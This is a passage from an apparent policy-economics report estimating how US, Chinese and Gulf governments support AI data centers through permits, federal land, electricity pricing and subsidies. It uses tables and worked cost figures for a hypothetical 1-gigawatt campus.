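Developers can seek most of these approvals at the same time, so the slowest one determines how long the project waits. The next table compares four versions of the same campus, with all figures in months. It assumes that zoning takes 9 months (an invented figure), that a federal lease requires a full environmental review, and that connecting a data center to the grid takes as long as connecting a power plant.

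| Site | Zoning | Federal review | Air permit | Grid | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private land, grid power | 9 | None | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| Federal land, grid power | None | 24 | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| Private land, own gas plant | 9 | None | 12 | Not needed at first | 12 |
| Federal land, own gas plant | None | 24 | 12 | Not needed at first | 24 |

If the campus on federal land uses grid power, waiving the environmental review saves no time at all. If it has its own gas plant, the waiver saves 12 months. The Carnegie model's losses from delay come to between $450 million and $590 million a month for a 1-gigawatt site, so:

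12 × $450–590 million = $5.4–7.1 billion

The $5.4 billion or more from the waiver is an advantage only over other users of federal land. A developer on private land with its own gas plant waits only 12 months without any waiver. The federal lease triggered the review, so waiving the review gives the federal site the same wait as the private one.

### What the July 2025 order changed

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to power plants, lines and other equipment built for them. Trump told agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could cover these projects and to propose new ones. A categorical exclusion is a class of action that an agency has decided needs no detailed environmental study. He also told agencies to presume that a federal loan or grant worth less than half of a project's cost does not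 trigger an environmental review.

The order also asked the EPA to speed up permits, including on contaminated land, and asked the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for work in wetlands and streams. It told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer sites. None of this affects a town's zoning vote. An exclusion doesn't replace an air permit, and a court can overturn it if the agency has interpreted the category too broadly.

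The order also opened the FAST-41 program to data centers such as the QTS project in Richmond. The program's public timetable can be valuable even if it doesn't shorten the review. The owner of the baseline campus must order its IT equipment well before the site is ready, and chips in a warehouse lose about $550 million of value a month. A developer that can predict its opening date one month more accurately might save that much. The saving would be far smaller for a project like QTS's if its remaining uncertainty came from the utility rather than a federal agency.

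### The SPEED Act and the law that passed instead

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them. It has not become law under that name. On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties released a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and Trump signed it on December 3 (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

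The new law limits how long opponents have to sue and narrows reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, according to Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026). It also makes issued permits harder to revoke and expands federal authority over the route and approval of some interstate transmission lines. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the deadline for lawsuits fell from five years to 150 days. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster permitting, called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permits in modern American history.

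The shorter deadline for lawsuits reduces risk more than it saves time. A lawsuit doesn't necessarily stop construction, but lenders may delay funding while one is still possible. Under the old rules, the backers of a power line could face a new suit years after they had started building. They will now know within about five months of the final approval whether anyone has sued.

The law helps mainly with the power lines, pipelines and plants that data centers depend on. Most data centers are on private land and need approval from state and local authorities, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*. Campaigners on both sides have exaggerated the law's effect on data centers. The environmental group Earthjustice warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", while some supporters said that it would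 not help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both descriptions.

Even for power lines, the gain will come late. IFP wrote in early 2025 that a new transmission line takes ten years on average to build and some take more than twenty. If the new law halved the average, a line started in December 2026 would open at the end of 2031, but the baseline campus is due to reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028. The law may help campuses in the 2030s a good deal but do hardly anything for training runs in the next two or three years.

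One provision limits the subsidy by requiring data centers to pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). This gives legal force to a promise that technology companies had made only to the White House. Wright described the requirement more broadly, saying that anyone developing a data center must now also develop the power to supply it. If regulators read the law his way, every large project could need to allow time to build a power plant.

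### Why the land itself is worth little

Land is around 1% of a data center's capital cost, or about $380 million for the baseline campus. At a 6% return, a rent-free site would save the campus's owner $23 million a year, or 0.3% of the campus's yearly cost. Rural land may be worth much less. The former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, covers about 3,550 acres. At an assumed price of $20,000 an acre, the property would be worth $71 million, about as much as a 1-gigawatt campus would lose from a delay of four or five days.

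The old nuclear sites offer infrastructure as well as land. Paducah and its sister plant at Portsmouth in Ohio enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an energy-intensive process that pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. At its peak, each plant drew well over a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a modern AI campus, so the government built strong grid connections there decades ago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists transmission capacity, water supply and fiber-optic cable among Paducah's advantages.

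A federal site also has a single owner. On private land, a developer might have to buy dozens of farms, and the last seller can hold out for a very high price. The Energy Department can lease the whole tract in one agreement.

The site's freedom from local control may be worth more. Federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. The administration is using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition, according to a news report summarized in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). But private companies on federal land must still follow some state laws. Congress requires federal facilities to follow state air pollution rules, as AI Now Institute notes. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit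 from a company mining in a national forest. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract for the Paducah campus.

It is less clear whether a campus on federal land would pay property tax. AI Now Institute treats public land as exempt from state and local tax and wants Congress to require a payment instead. The land itself is exempt, but the developer would own the servers and probably the buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Michigan could tax a company for using tax-exempt federal property in its business, so the tax treatment depends on state law and the wording of the lease. The Energy Department seems to expect some tax from the sites, since Wright promised "increased tax revenue" for nearby communities when he announced the Paducah project.

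The next table roughly estimates the value of these advantages for the baseline campus. It assumes a 1% property tax on buildings and on half the purchase price of servers, paid for twelve years and discounted at 6%. The chance of a zoning refusal, the time a refusal would cost and the time saved by an existing grid connection are invented for the example.

| Advantage | Assumption | Value ($ billion) |
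|---|---|---|
| Free land | Worth 1% of capital cost | 0.4 |
| No property tax | $246 million a year | 2.1 |
| No zoning vote | 30% chance of a refusal that costs 9 months | 1.2–1.6 |
| Existing grid connection | 6 months saved | 2.7–3.5 |

An analyst shouldn't simply add up these four benefits. If the grid connection is the slowest step, a zoning dispute that ends before the power arrives doesn't delay the project. The property tax saving is zero if the state taxes the campus like any other. Free land is the most certain benefit, but also the smallest.

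Paducah's groundwater is contaminated, and the Energy Department expects to finish cleaning up the site in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Very little of that sum is support for AI, because the government would have to clean up the site anyway. Only extra spending to get the data center's part of the site ready sooner would count as support.

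### The unpublished rents

The Energy Department has not published the rents or main lease terms for its data center sites. Its announcement of the Paducah deal names the developer, the power company and three local utilities, but omits what Brookfield will pay for the site.

An ordinary land rent of $23 million a year would make little difference to the cost of compute. But if a federal site really let a developer open a year early, the developer should be willing to pay far more than the land is worth. A gain of $5.4 billion, spread over twelve years at 6%, comes to:

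$5.4 billion ÷ 8.38 = $644 million a year

At that rent, the developer would be no better off than on a private site that opened a year later, and the government would have charged full price for the time saved. At $23 million a year, nearly all the gain would go to the developer. So whether a fast site is a subsidy depends on the rent, even though the rent is too small to matter as a cost. Competition for the sites should have pushed rents up somewhat. Without seeing the leases, nobody outside the department can tell how much, or whether the department chose the winners on price.

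### Four former nuclear weapons sites

The department's data center projects were at very different stages in the second half of 2026.

| Site | Developer | Plan | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank, with AEP Ohio | 10 GW of new generation and a data center | Groundbreaking held |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of gas plants, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer chosen, state approval of power contract pending |
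| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Data center and on-site power plant | Lease talks |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two tracts of 95 and 150 acres | Proposals turned down for now |

Portsmouth is by far the largest. If all 10 gigawatts of its generation went to computing, it could supply almost nine campuses the size of the baseline. The old grid lines that once fed the uranium plant may be enough for a first phase, but they can't carry several times the power they were built for. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is paying for $4.2 billion of new transmission in Ohio, apparently for this project.

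Paducah is closer in size to the baseline. About 1.2 of its 1.8 gigawatts will be computing capacity, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). The plan calls for upgrading the existing transmission lines there too. The new gas plants would connect to the grid as well as the campus, and the department expects them to have surplus power.

At Savannah River, where the government once made tritium and plutonium for nuclear weapons, the department chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease. Being chosen doesn't guarantee Amentum a site. At Oak Ridge, the department promoted two tracts at an industry event in October 2025, asked for proposals and received some by the December deadline. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by late August 2026 the department was turning them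 down for the time being to complete the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman for the department's Oak Ridge cleanup office said that it might still use the land for data centers.

The two counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these don't apply inside the city, and the department did not give local opposition as a reason. The episode shows the risk to bidders of relying on a single landlord. If the department changes its priorities, the ten months a company spends on a federal proposal are wasted, whereas a company that loses one farm can buy another nearby.

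The Interior Department has much more land to offer, mostly in the West. The Washington Sun reported in September 2026 that the administration was considering more data centers on public lands than previously known. Much of that land is empty and lacks the power lines and water pipes that make Paducah attractive, so a developer would have to build almost everything. The land's best feature may be its geothermal energy. IFP notes that promising geothermal resources overlap with areas that the department's Bureau of Land Management can readily lease.

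### Are federal sites any faster?

Speed was supposed to be the main advantage of these sites, with the first ones running by the end of 2027. The Energy Department asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025 and announced Brookfield as the developer in July 2026. The department now expects construction to finish in 2031, about five years after the announcement, and Tamborrino gives 2032.

Private developers have built much faster. Amazon announced its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in spring 2024, and the site had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity by mid-2026. xAI's data center in Memphis reportedly had a grid connection of only 8 megawatts when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade, as Works in Progress describes.

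The comparison is somewhat unfair to Paducah. Its date covers the whole project, including 2 gigawatts of gas plants, and some of its chips could be running well before 2031. New Carlisle and Memphis also started when power equipment was easier to get. In early 2025, IFP wrote that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A developer that ordered turbines for a private site in 2026 might finish no sooner than NextEra.

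A shortage of turbines would explain Paducah's date better than slow permits would, and federal land does nothing to relieve it. The value of the site therefore depends on what else Brookfield could have built. If its best private site would have opened in 2032, Paducah's 1.2 gigawatts of computing come a year early:

1.2 × $5.4–7.1 billion = $6.5–8.5 billion

If a private site could have opened in 2030, Brookfield has lost about as much by choosing Paducah. Brookfield manages over $1 trillion of assets and presumably considered its alternatives, so it more likely gained than lost. But the gain could come from lower costs, the absence of a zoning fight or federal backing for the project rather than from speed. There is no evidence so far that any Energy Department site can open sooner than a good private one.

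### Delays that governments impose

A full account of state support should subtract the delays that governments impose. Polling by Heatmap News found that 71% of Americans would now oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Liu and colleagues report that in the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 complete bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pauses or on conditions such as the use of renewable energy. New York has halted large new sites.

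At the same monthly rate as before, a two-year halt would cost a 1-gigawatt campus:

24 × $450–590 million = $10.8–14.2 billion

The two-year figure is more than any of the advantages of federal land in the table above, but it assumes that the owner has nowhere else to build. An owner who loses six months by moving to another state is worse off by $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion. One who already has a second site ready loses little more than the money spent on the first. Large technology companies usually look at several sites at once, so a single ban costs them much less than the two-year figure suggests. The cost rises as bans spread and good alternatives become harder to find.

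Multiplying each project's size by the months gained or lost puts speedups and delays on the same scale. If Paducah opens a year early, the gain is 1.2 gigawatts × 12 months, or 14.4 gigawatt-months. A six-month delay to 2.4 gigawatts of private projects would offset that gain. With dozens of local measures in force, delays on that scale are quite plausible, although many of the places that voted for a ban may never have had a large project to lose. American governments could therefore be slowing construction overall, despite considerable federal effort to speed it up.

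Local bans also make federal land more valuable. If the chance of a zoning refusal in the earlier example rose from 30% to 60%, the value of avoiding the vote would double, to between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion. That gives developers a reason to seek federal sites even if construction takes just as long. But using federal land to get around local voters may provoke states into using the powers they still have. The new permitting law weakens some of those powers, such as the power to challenge projects over water quality, and an EPA rule issued the day before Trump signed the law limits state water reviews further, according to Portuondo. States still issue most air permits, however, and their utility regulators can refuse a power contract like the one at Paducah.

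## Measuring China's support through power, land and approvals

American states and counties can hold up a project that the federal government wants. In China, the central government decides which regions should host large data centers, state companies run the grid, and provinces compete for projects by offering cheap power, land and quick approvals. Provinces publish some of these terms. The largest reported benefit is half-price electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips, but the reports rely on unnamed sources.

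### Who sets the price of power

The market sets only one part of a Chinese industrial user's electricity price, as RMI's *2024 China Power Market Outlook* (2025) explains. Government regulators control most of the rest. The table uses State Grid's June 2026 price list for Henan province to break down the price for large users connected at 220 kilovolts or more.

| Part of the price | Who sets it | Yuan per kWh |
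|---|---|---|
| Generation | Contracts between power plants and buyers | 0.319 |
| Line losses | Regulators approve the loss rate | 0.016 |
| Grid charge | Regulators | 0.103 |
| System operation fee | Regulators | 0.118 |
| Government levies | Government | 0.029 |
| Demand charge | Regulators | 0.042 |
| Total | | 0.63 |

The demand charge is 30.5 yuan a month for each kilowatt of a user's peak demand. That comes to 0.042 yuan per kilowatt-hour for a campus that always runs at full power, and more than twice that for a typical large user in Henan. The generation price is what State Grid pays when it buys power on a customer's behalf. A big data center can instead sign its own contract with a power plant, and most of the savings come from these contracts.

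At 7 yuan to the dollar, the total is about 9 cents. The baseline campus would pay roughly $900 million a year in Henan, a fifth more than at the American price of 7.5 cents. Chinese power is therefore not cheap everywhere. However, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States and that some technology leaders expect this to decide the AI race.

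### Why parts of the west are cheap

A China Mobile manager in Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, gave a delivered electricity price of 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour and said this was 0.2 to 0.3 yuan lower than in the east (陈, 2026, *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？*, China Electronics News). Inner Mongolia Daily gave a price of about 0.36 yuan for Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in August 2026. At that price, the baseline campus would pay about $520 million a year. Both figures come from people promoting local data centers, and the Hohhot figure may leave out the demand charge.

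Other western provinces charge much more. State Grid's February 2026 price list for Shaanxi, which borders Gansu, shows 0.61 yuan before the demand charge for large users at 110 kilovolts. That is slightly above Henan's June price at the same voltage.

The cheap areas have more wind and solar power than they can use or send elsewhere. Grid operators then tell some wind and solar farms to cut their output, a practice known as curtailment. The largest data center clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions with the highest curtailment rates, as Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out. A wind farm that would otherwise stand idle gains from selling at almost any price, so a low price for surplus power is a natural advantage and not a subsidy. The surplus may well last, since China plans to have 2,800 gigawatts of wind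 and solar by 2030, according to Patel and Liu (2026), in *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?*

Users pay some of the cost of this expansion through the system operation fee. RMI's *2026 China Power Market Outlook* (2026) links changes in the fee to the prices promised to renewable plants and to payments that keep other plants available. As a result, when the generation price falls, the full bill can fall by less.

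The surplus also comes at particular hours. Wholesale prices have gone below zero on sunny, windy afternoons in Shandong and Sichuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*. Experts in the article suggest moving computing that isn't urgent into those hours. This makes sense for chips with spare time, but the owner of a campus full of new chips loses far more by pausing them than it saves on electricity. Even at Henan's peak price of 0.888 yuan, an hour of power for the baseline campus costs about $146,000, while the buildings and equipment cost $844,000 an hour whether or not they are working.

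### Moving computing west

China launched its "East Data, West Computing" project in 2022 to put more data centers near this power. The project has eight national hubs and ten data center clusters, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) explains that western sites were to take work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage and offline analysis, while services that need a fast response stayed in the east. AI training can also tolerate a delay, so it is well suited to the western sites. Inner Mongolia Daily reports delays of no more than 5 milliseconds from Hohhot to the Beijing area and no more than 20 milliseconds to the Shanghai area.

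In July 2024, central government agencies tightened the project's rules in an action plan for data centers. The plan called for the hub regions to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and for new data centers at the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

The national energy plan of June 2026 went further. Ma notes that it treats computing as a source of electricity demand to plan the grid around and promotes "green direct connection", which the previous plan never mentioned. In this arrangement, a wind or solar farm supplies a data center over a dedicated line. The first large project of this kind for data centers, a 500-megawatt solar farm at Zhongwei in Ningxia, began supplying power on May 2, 2026, according to the news site Huanqiu. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm was due to join it in September.

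Xinhua reports that together the two can cover the Zhongwei cluster's demand of 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The baseline campus uses 10.07 billion. At Zhongwei's ratio of capacity to demand, it would need almost 9 gigawatts of wind and solar, and it would still need another source on calm nights.

A dedicated line can also save part of the grid charge. If the baseline campus got 80% of its electricity this way and avoided Henan's charge on all of it, the saving would be:

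10.07 billion kWh × 80% × 0.103 yuan = 830 million yuan, or $119 million a year

That is an upper limit because local renewable projects also face a new grid charge, which RMI describes as based on the capacity they reserve instead of the energy they draw. As with PJM's co-located data centers, the remaining saving is fair only if that charge covers the cost of backup.

### The reported half-price discounts

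On November 4, 2025, the Financial Times reported power discounts of up to half the bill in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Its sources were "people familiar with the policy", according to investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* (2025), which names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running domestic chips. Many other outlets repeated the story, including The Standard in *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, but they relied on the same report and so don't confirm it.

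The reported prices are also hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that the discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan. If that is half price, the full price would be 0.8 yuan, well above what large users pay in Henan or Shaanxi. The discounted price is also nearly the same as the one Qingyang advertised six months later, which the China Mobile manager attributed to wind and solar supply. Perhaps Qingyang's price already included a subsidy, or the sources measured the discount against a much higher price than data centers in western China paid.

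Official documents confirm smaller benefits. In August 2022, Gansu's provincial government announced that data companies would pay no demand charge until the end of 2025 and promised to arrange low-priced contracts with hydro, wind and solar plants. Inner Mongolia's regional government issued a three-year policy in June 2024 that promises to keep power prices low for data centers in its main cluster and encourages them to sign multi-year contracts with renewable plants. Neither published text includes a 50% discount or a condition about chips, although Inner Mongolia removed parts of its policy before publication. An advertisement in 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily, describes the 20 measures in Guizhou's 2026 guide to AI funding only as targeted support.

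Hohhot's published budget is too small to cover such a discount on a large campus. 廉 (2026) reports in the official statistics newspaper that the city sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that help customers rent computing. Halving Hohhot's power price of 0.36 yuan for the baseline campus alone would cost 1.8 billion yuan, 14 times the fund. A state-owned utility or power plant could absorb the cost without it appearing in the city's budget.

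There are still reasons to take the report seriously. Local governments elsewhere openly subsidize power for computing. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers payments toward electricity use, according to 张 and 徐 (2026) in the same newspaper. Provinces would also have a reason to keep a new discount quiet, because the 2024 action plan directed them to end the price discounts they had created for energy-intensive industries. The chip condition could come from a national rule, since Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive any state money, according to a Reuters report cited by Semafor.

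The discount is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, so an analyst should list it separately from documented support. The table shows the value of each item for the baseline campus. The items overlap, so their values can't be added together.

| Item | Calculation | $ million per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half off a full price of 0.8 yuan | 10.07 billion kWh × 0.40 yuan | 575 | Unnamed sources |
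| Half off Qingyang's 0.398 yuan | 10.07 billion kWh × 0.199 yuan | 286 | Unnamed sources, applied to a local price |
| Qingyang's price compared with the east | 10.07 billion kWh × 0.2–0.3 yuan | 288–432 | China Mobile manager |
| Demand charge waived | 1.15 million kW × 32 yuan × 12 months | 63 | Gansu's policy, at Shaanxi's rate |

Only the waiver is both documented and clearly a subsidy, and it was due to end in 2025. Most of the price gap between Qingyang and the east could reflect cheaper supply. The Financial Times's sources also described cash incentives large enough to pay for running a data center for about a year. These are grants, so they count as direct support.

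### When the discount only makes up for weaker chips

A company that switches to a less efficient chip pays for more electricity to do the same work. A discount gives it an advantage over its old position only if the price falls by more than energy use rises:

relative power cost = relative energy use × (1 − discount)

A chip that uses 40% more electricity than another for the same work, but runs on electricity at half the price, costs 70% as much to power (1.4 × 0.5). With the same discount, a chip that uses 2.5 times as much electricity costs 125% as much to power. The electricity discount needed to break even is 1 − (1 ÷ relative energy use).

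| Energy for the same work, Nvidia chip = 1 | Power cost at half price | Discount needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 65% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 33% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 125% | 60% |

Published accounts of the Financial Times report disagree about which rows apply. Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20, according to techchannel.news' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency* says they are 30% to 50% less efficient. These claims differ because a chip that is 50% less efficient does half as much work per kilowatt-hour, so it needs twice the energy, not 50% more. If Wccftech's description is right, the least efficient chips in the range would need half-price electricity just to match the H20's power costs.

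The H20 is a less powerful version of its chips that Nvidia designed for China. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs about 2.5 times as much energy per unit of computing as the GB200 system that American companies have been using, according to SemiAnalysis figures in AIGazine's *China subsidizes AI power costs to boost chip industry*. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, as Trivium China explains, so its systems need more power to match Nvidia's.

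So half-price power is a net advantage for a company that would otherwise have run H20s and loses less than half its efficiency by switching, but it only partly compensates a company that would otherwise have run GB200s. In both cases the discount also helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, because it removes one reason to avoid their products.

Compared with a campus in the United States, the Chinese one still pays more. To match the computing of a 1-gigawatt campus with GB200 chips, a Huawei site would need 2.5 gigawatts of IT power. At the same PUE and Hohhot's 0.36 yuan, its electricity would cost:

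2.5 × 10.07 billion kWh × 0.36 yuan = 9.1 billion yuan, or $1.3 billion a year

The American campus pays $755 million. The difference of about $540 million is large relative to a power bill but only 7% of the baseline's total yearly cost. Xinhua cites industry estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, but those costs exclude the purchase of the chips. The extra 1.5 gigawatts of cooling, transformers and grid connections may be a bigger burden, and a discount on electricity does not cover it.

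### How much of the grid spending helps data centers

State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity grid, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan in fixed assets from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years (Zheng, 2026, *State Grid plans massive investments for 15th Five-Year Plan*). That averages 800 billion yuan a year, compared with a record 650 billion in 2025 (Oman Observer, 2026, *China grid investment to hit record $574 bn*). With the other grid companies, the planned total exceeds 5 trillion yuan (Global Transmission, *China's power grid investment to exceed CNY5 trillion under 15th Five-Year Plan*).

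Very little of State Grid's planned spending can count as a subsidy to AI. The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. That would be about 6% of national consumption, and 6% of State Grid's plan is 240 billion yuan. Data centers' share of the growth in demand is larger. The forecast implies national consumption of 13.3 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2030. If 2025 generation of 10.6 trillion is used as the baseline, data centers would account for roughly 23% of the increase, and that share of the plan would be about 930 billion yuan.

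Both sums are gross spending, which users repay through grid charges. The subsidy is whatever those charges don't cover. If State Grid accepted a return one percentage point below normal on the full 4 trillion yuan, it would forgo 40 billion yuan a year. If data centers received between 6% and 23% of that benefit, divided among them by electricity use in 2030, the baseline campus would gain between $4 million and $17 million a year. The figure for the federal loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power was similar, at $19 million for each percentage point of interest.

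The investment could be worth more if it let data centers connect sooner, but there is little evidence that they connect quickly. A researcher at the grid company in northern Hebei, where data centers already use more than 10% of the electricity, told Yicai Global that a project there waits at least three to five years if it needs a substation of 220 kilovolts or more. The median wait for American power plants was 55 months. Northern Hebei is close to Beijing and in heavy demand, so a site in Gansu may well connect faster.

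Flexible use of power may shorten some of these waits. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centers in the area cut their demand by more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes. A grid operator that can count on such cuts needs less spare capacity for each new site, but the centers must have work they can delay.

### Approvals, energy quotas and land

A large data center in China must pass an energy review before it can go ahead, though the country has no close equivalent of the American zoning fight. The review works as a permit because officials can reject a project that uses too much energy or is in the wrong place. The 2024 action plan set a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large data centers by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for those at national hubs. The baseline campus, at 1.15, would meet both limits. Shanghai's 2026 inspection program covers computing sites with more than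 800 standard racks, according to a notice from the city's industry regulator (上海市经济信息化委, *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026).

PUE does not measure chip efficiency, so a data center whose chips need 2.5 times as much energy for the same work can still meet a PUE limit if its cooling is efficient. The action plan also required new sites to use efficient servers and called for standards on energy per unit of computing, which would address this weakness. Such standards, if strict, would conflict with the policy of promoting Chinese chips unless officials set separate limits for those chips.

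Energy quotas determine which projects go ahead. Provinces have had to keep energy use within national targets, so each new data center competes with factories for room under the limit. Gansu's 2022 measures gave projects in the Qingyang cluster priority for quotas and left those elsewhere to find their own. The province also said it would ask Beijing to exclude data centers from its energy total. The action plan told local officials to speed up reviews for computing centers in the national AI program. Priority in the queue might be worth more than cheap power, but nobody can estimate its value without knowing how long a project would otherwise have waited.

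Inner Mongolia also offers a benefit that has no parallel in the U.S. federal programs. A computing center with at least 10 billion yuan of investment and more than 10,000 petaflops of capacity can receive a quota to build wind or solar power once the center opens. The baseline campus, at $37.9 billion, would easily meet the investment threshold. The policy specifies only an "appropriate" amount, so the quota's value is uncertain too.

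Gansu allows officials in Qingyang to start the price of industrial land for priority projects at 70% of the national minimum, as long as the price covers the government's costs. It also offers long leases and lets companies lease first and buy later. If land is 1% of the baseline's capital cost, a 30% discount saves:

$380 million × 30% = $114 million

At a 6% return, that is $7 million a year, and rural Gansu land probably costs much less to begin with. Gansu also halved property and land use taxes for qualifying data companies from 2022 to 2024.

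Hohhot has shortened approvals by letting companies start construction after promising to meet the rules. Inner Mongolia Daily reports that a probiotics factory began construction about 120 days early this way. A data center would gain the same 120 days only if its power connection were ready.

### Idle and badly placed capacity

Because provinces compete for data centers, some have built more than they can fill. China usually measures how full a data center is by rack occupancy, the share of its racks that hold servers. The 2024 action plan set a target of at least 60% average occupancy nationwide by the end of 2025, so meeting the target could still have left up to 40% of racks empty. Under the plan, cities where data center occupancy was below 50% a year or more after the centers opened were not to plan new clusters or large data centers. Gansu had adopted a similar rule in 2022.

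Unused capacity wastes more money when the chips are already installed. If 40% of the baseline's buildings, cooling and electrical plant had no equipment to serve, the owner would waste about $300 million a year, compared with about $2.7 billion if the chips were installed but idle 40% of the time. Rack occupancy doesn't measure this idle time, because a rack counts as occupied even if its servers have no work.

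Measured utilization rates vary widely. China Mobile's site in Qingyang had 85% of its racks occupied in May 2026, 陈 reports, with customers including Alibaba and the model developers MiniMax and Kimi. At Gui'an, Guizhou's main cluster, operators had planned 1.448 million racks as of August 2025 but had powered only 161,800, or 11%, according to gywb.cn (2025), the local newspaper group's website. Many of the planned racks may never have been built, so the figure is better evidence of overambitious plans than of idle equipment.

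Scattered capacity may be a more serious problem for training. Guizhou's 50 main data centers, counting those under construction, had a combined capacity of 176,570 petaflops in July 2026. An Nvidia H100 does about one petaflop at the precision normally used for such figures, so the whole province has roughly as much computing power as 180,000 H100s. Stargate UAE should have as much as 2 million H100s would provide when it is finished. Divided evenly, Guizhou's capacity comes to about 3,500 H100s per site. Some sites must be much larger, but most are too small for a frontier training run, however cheap their power is.

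TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* lists cool weather, cheap land and renewable power among Guizhou's attractions. The province's heavy debt makes its position riskier, because it may struggle to keep paying for power discounts. The operator of a data center built to last 15 years would then pay full price for power for most of that time.

State ownership could hide a larger subsidy. The biggest American technology companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as their four largest Chinese counterparts, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Ma cites. Ma suggests that Chinese companies may need to spend less because they also use state-backed data centers. A state company with empty halls might rent out a campus like the baseline at 10% below cost to fill its racks, without any official calling the discount a subsidy.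 Its customers would then save $815 million a year, more than they would from half-price power.

Since 2024 the government has tried to find customers for existing capacity as well as limiting new sites. Inner Mongolia refunds customers 30% of what they spend on its trading platform, up to 2 million yuan each a year, if they buy at least 1 million yuan's worth. By August 2026 the platform had arranged only 98 deals, worth a total of 127 million yuan (about $18 million). This suggests that the platform has done little to increase use of the chips, though it doesn't measure how busy they are, because most customers probably sign contracts directly with data centers.

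A June 2026 plan from Chongqing instead calls for using computing from Xinjiang, in the far west, where Chongqing companies can help build large clusters. In September, the industry ministry named the first 17 provincial nodes of a national network for sharing computing, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). China's three big telecom companies and the provincial grid company will jointly run Guizhou's node. The network should help a hospital or a small developer find spare chips in another province, but a frontier training run still needs a few very large sites, which depend on China getting enough advanced chips.

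## Measuring Gulf support through power, land and approvals

Gulf governments can make computing cheap without a tax break or a published discount, because state companies usually supply the fuel, electricity and grid, and often the land. In Abu Dhabi, state-owned EWEC buys power from the plants, the TAQA group runs the grid, and the government sets customer prices, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide. An analyst therefore has to estimate what the power costs the state before calling any price a subsidy.

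### What large users pay

Abu Dhabi charges customers connected directly to its high-voltage transmission network 23.1 fils per kilowatt-hour, or 6.3 cents. TAQA Distribution's *Utility Tariff 2025* (2025) fixes that price until the end of 2027. The table compares it with other published prices and applies each to the baseline campus, which uses 10.07 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

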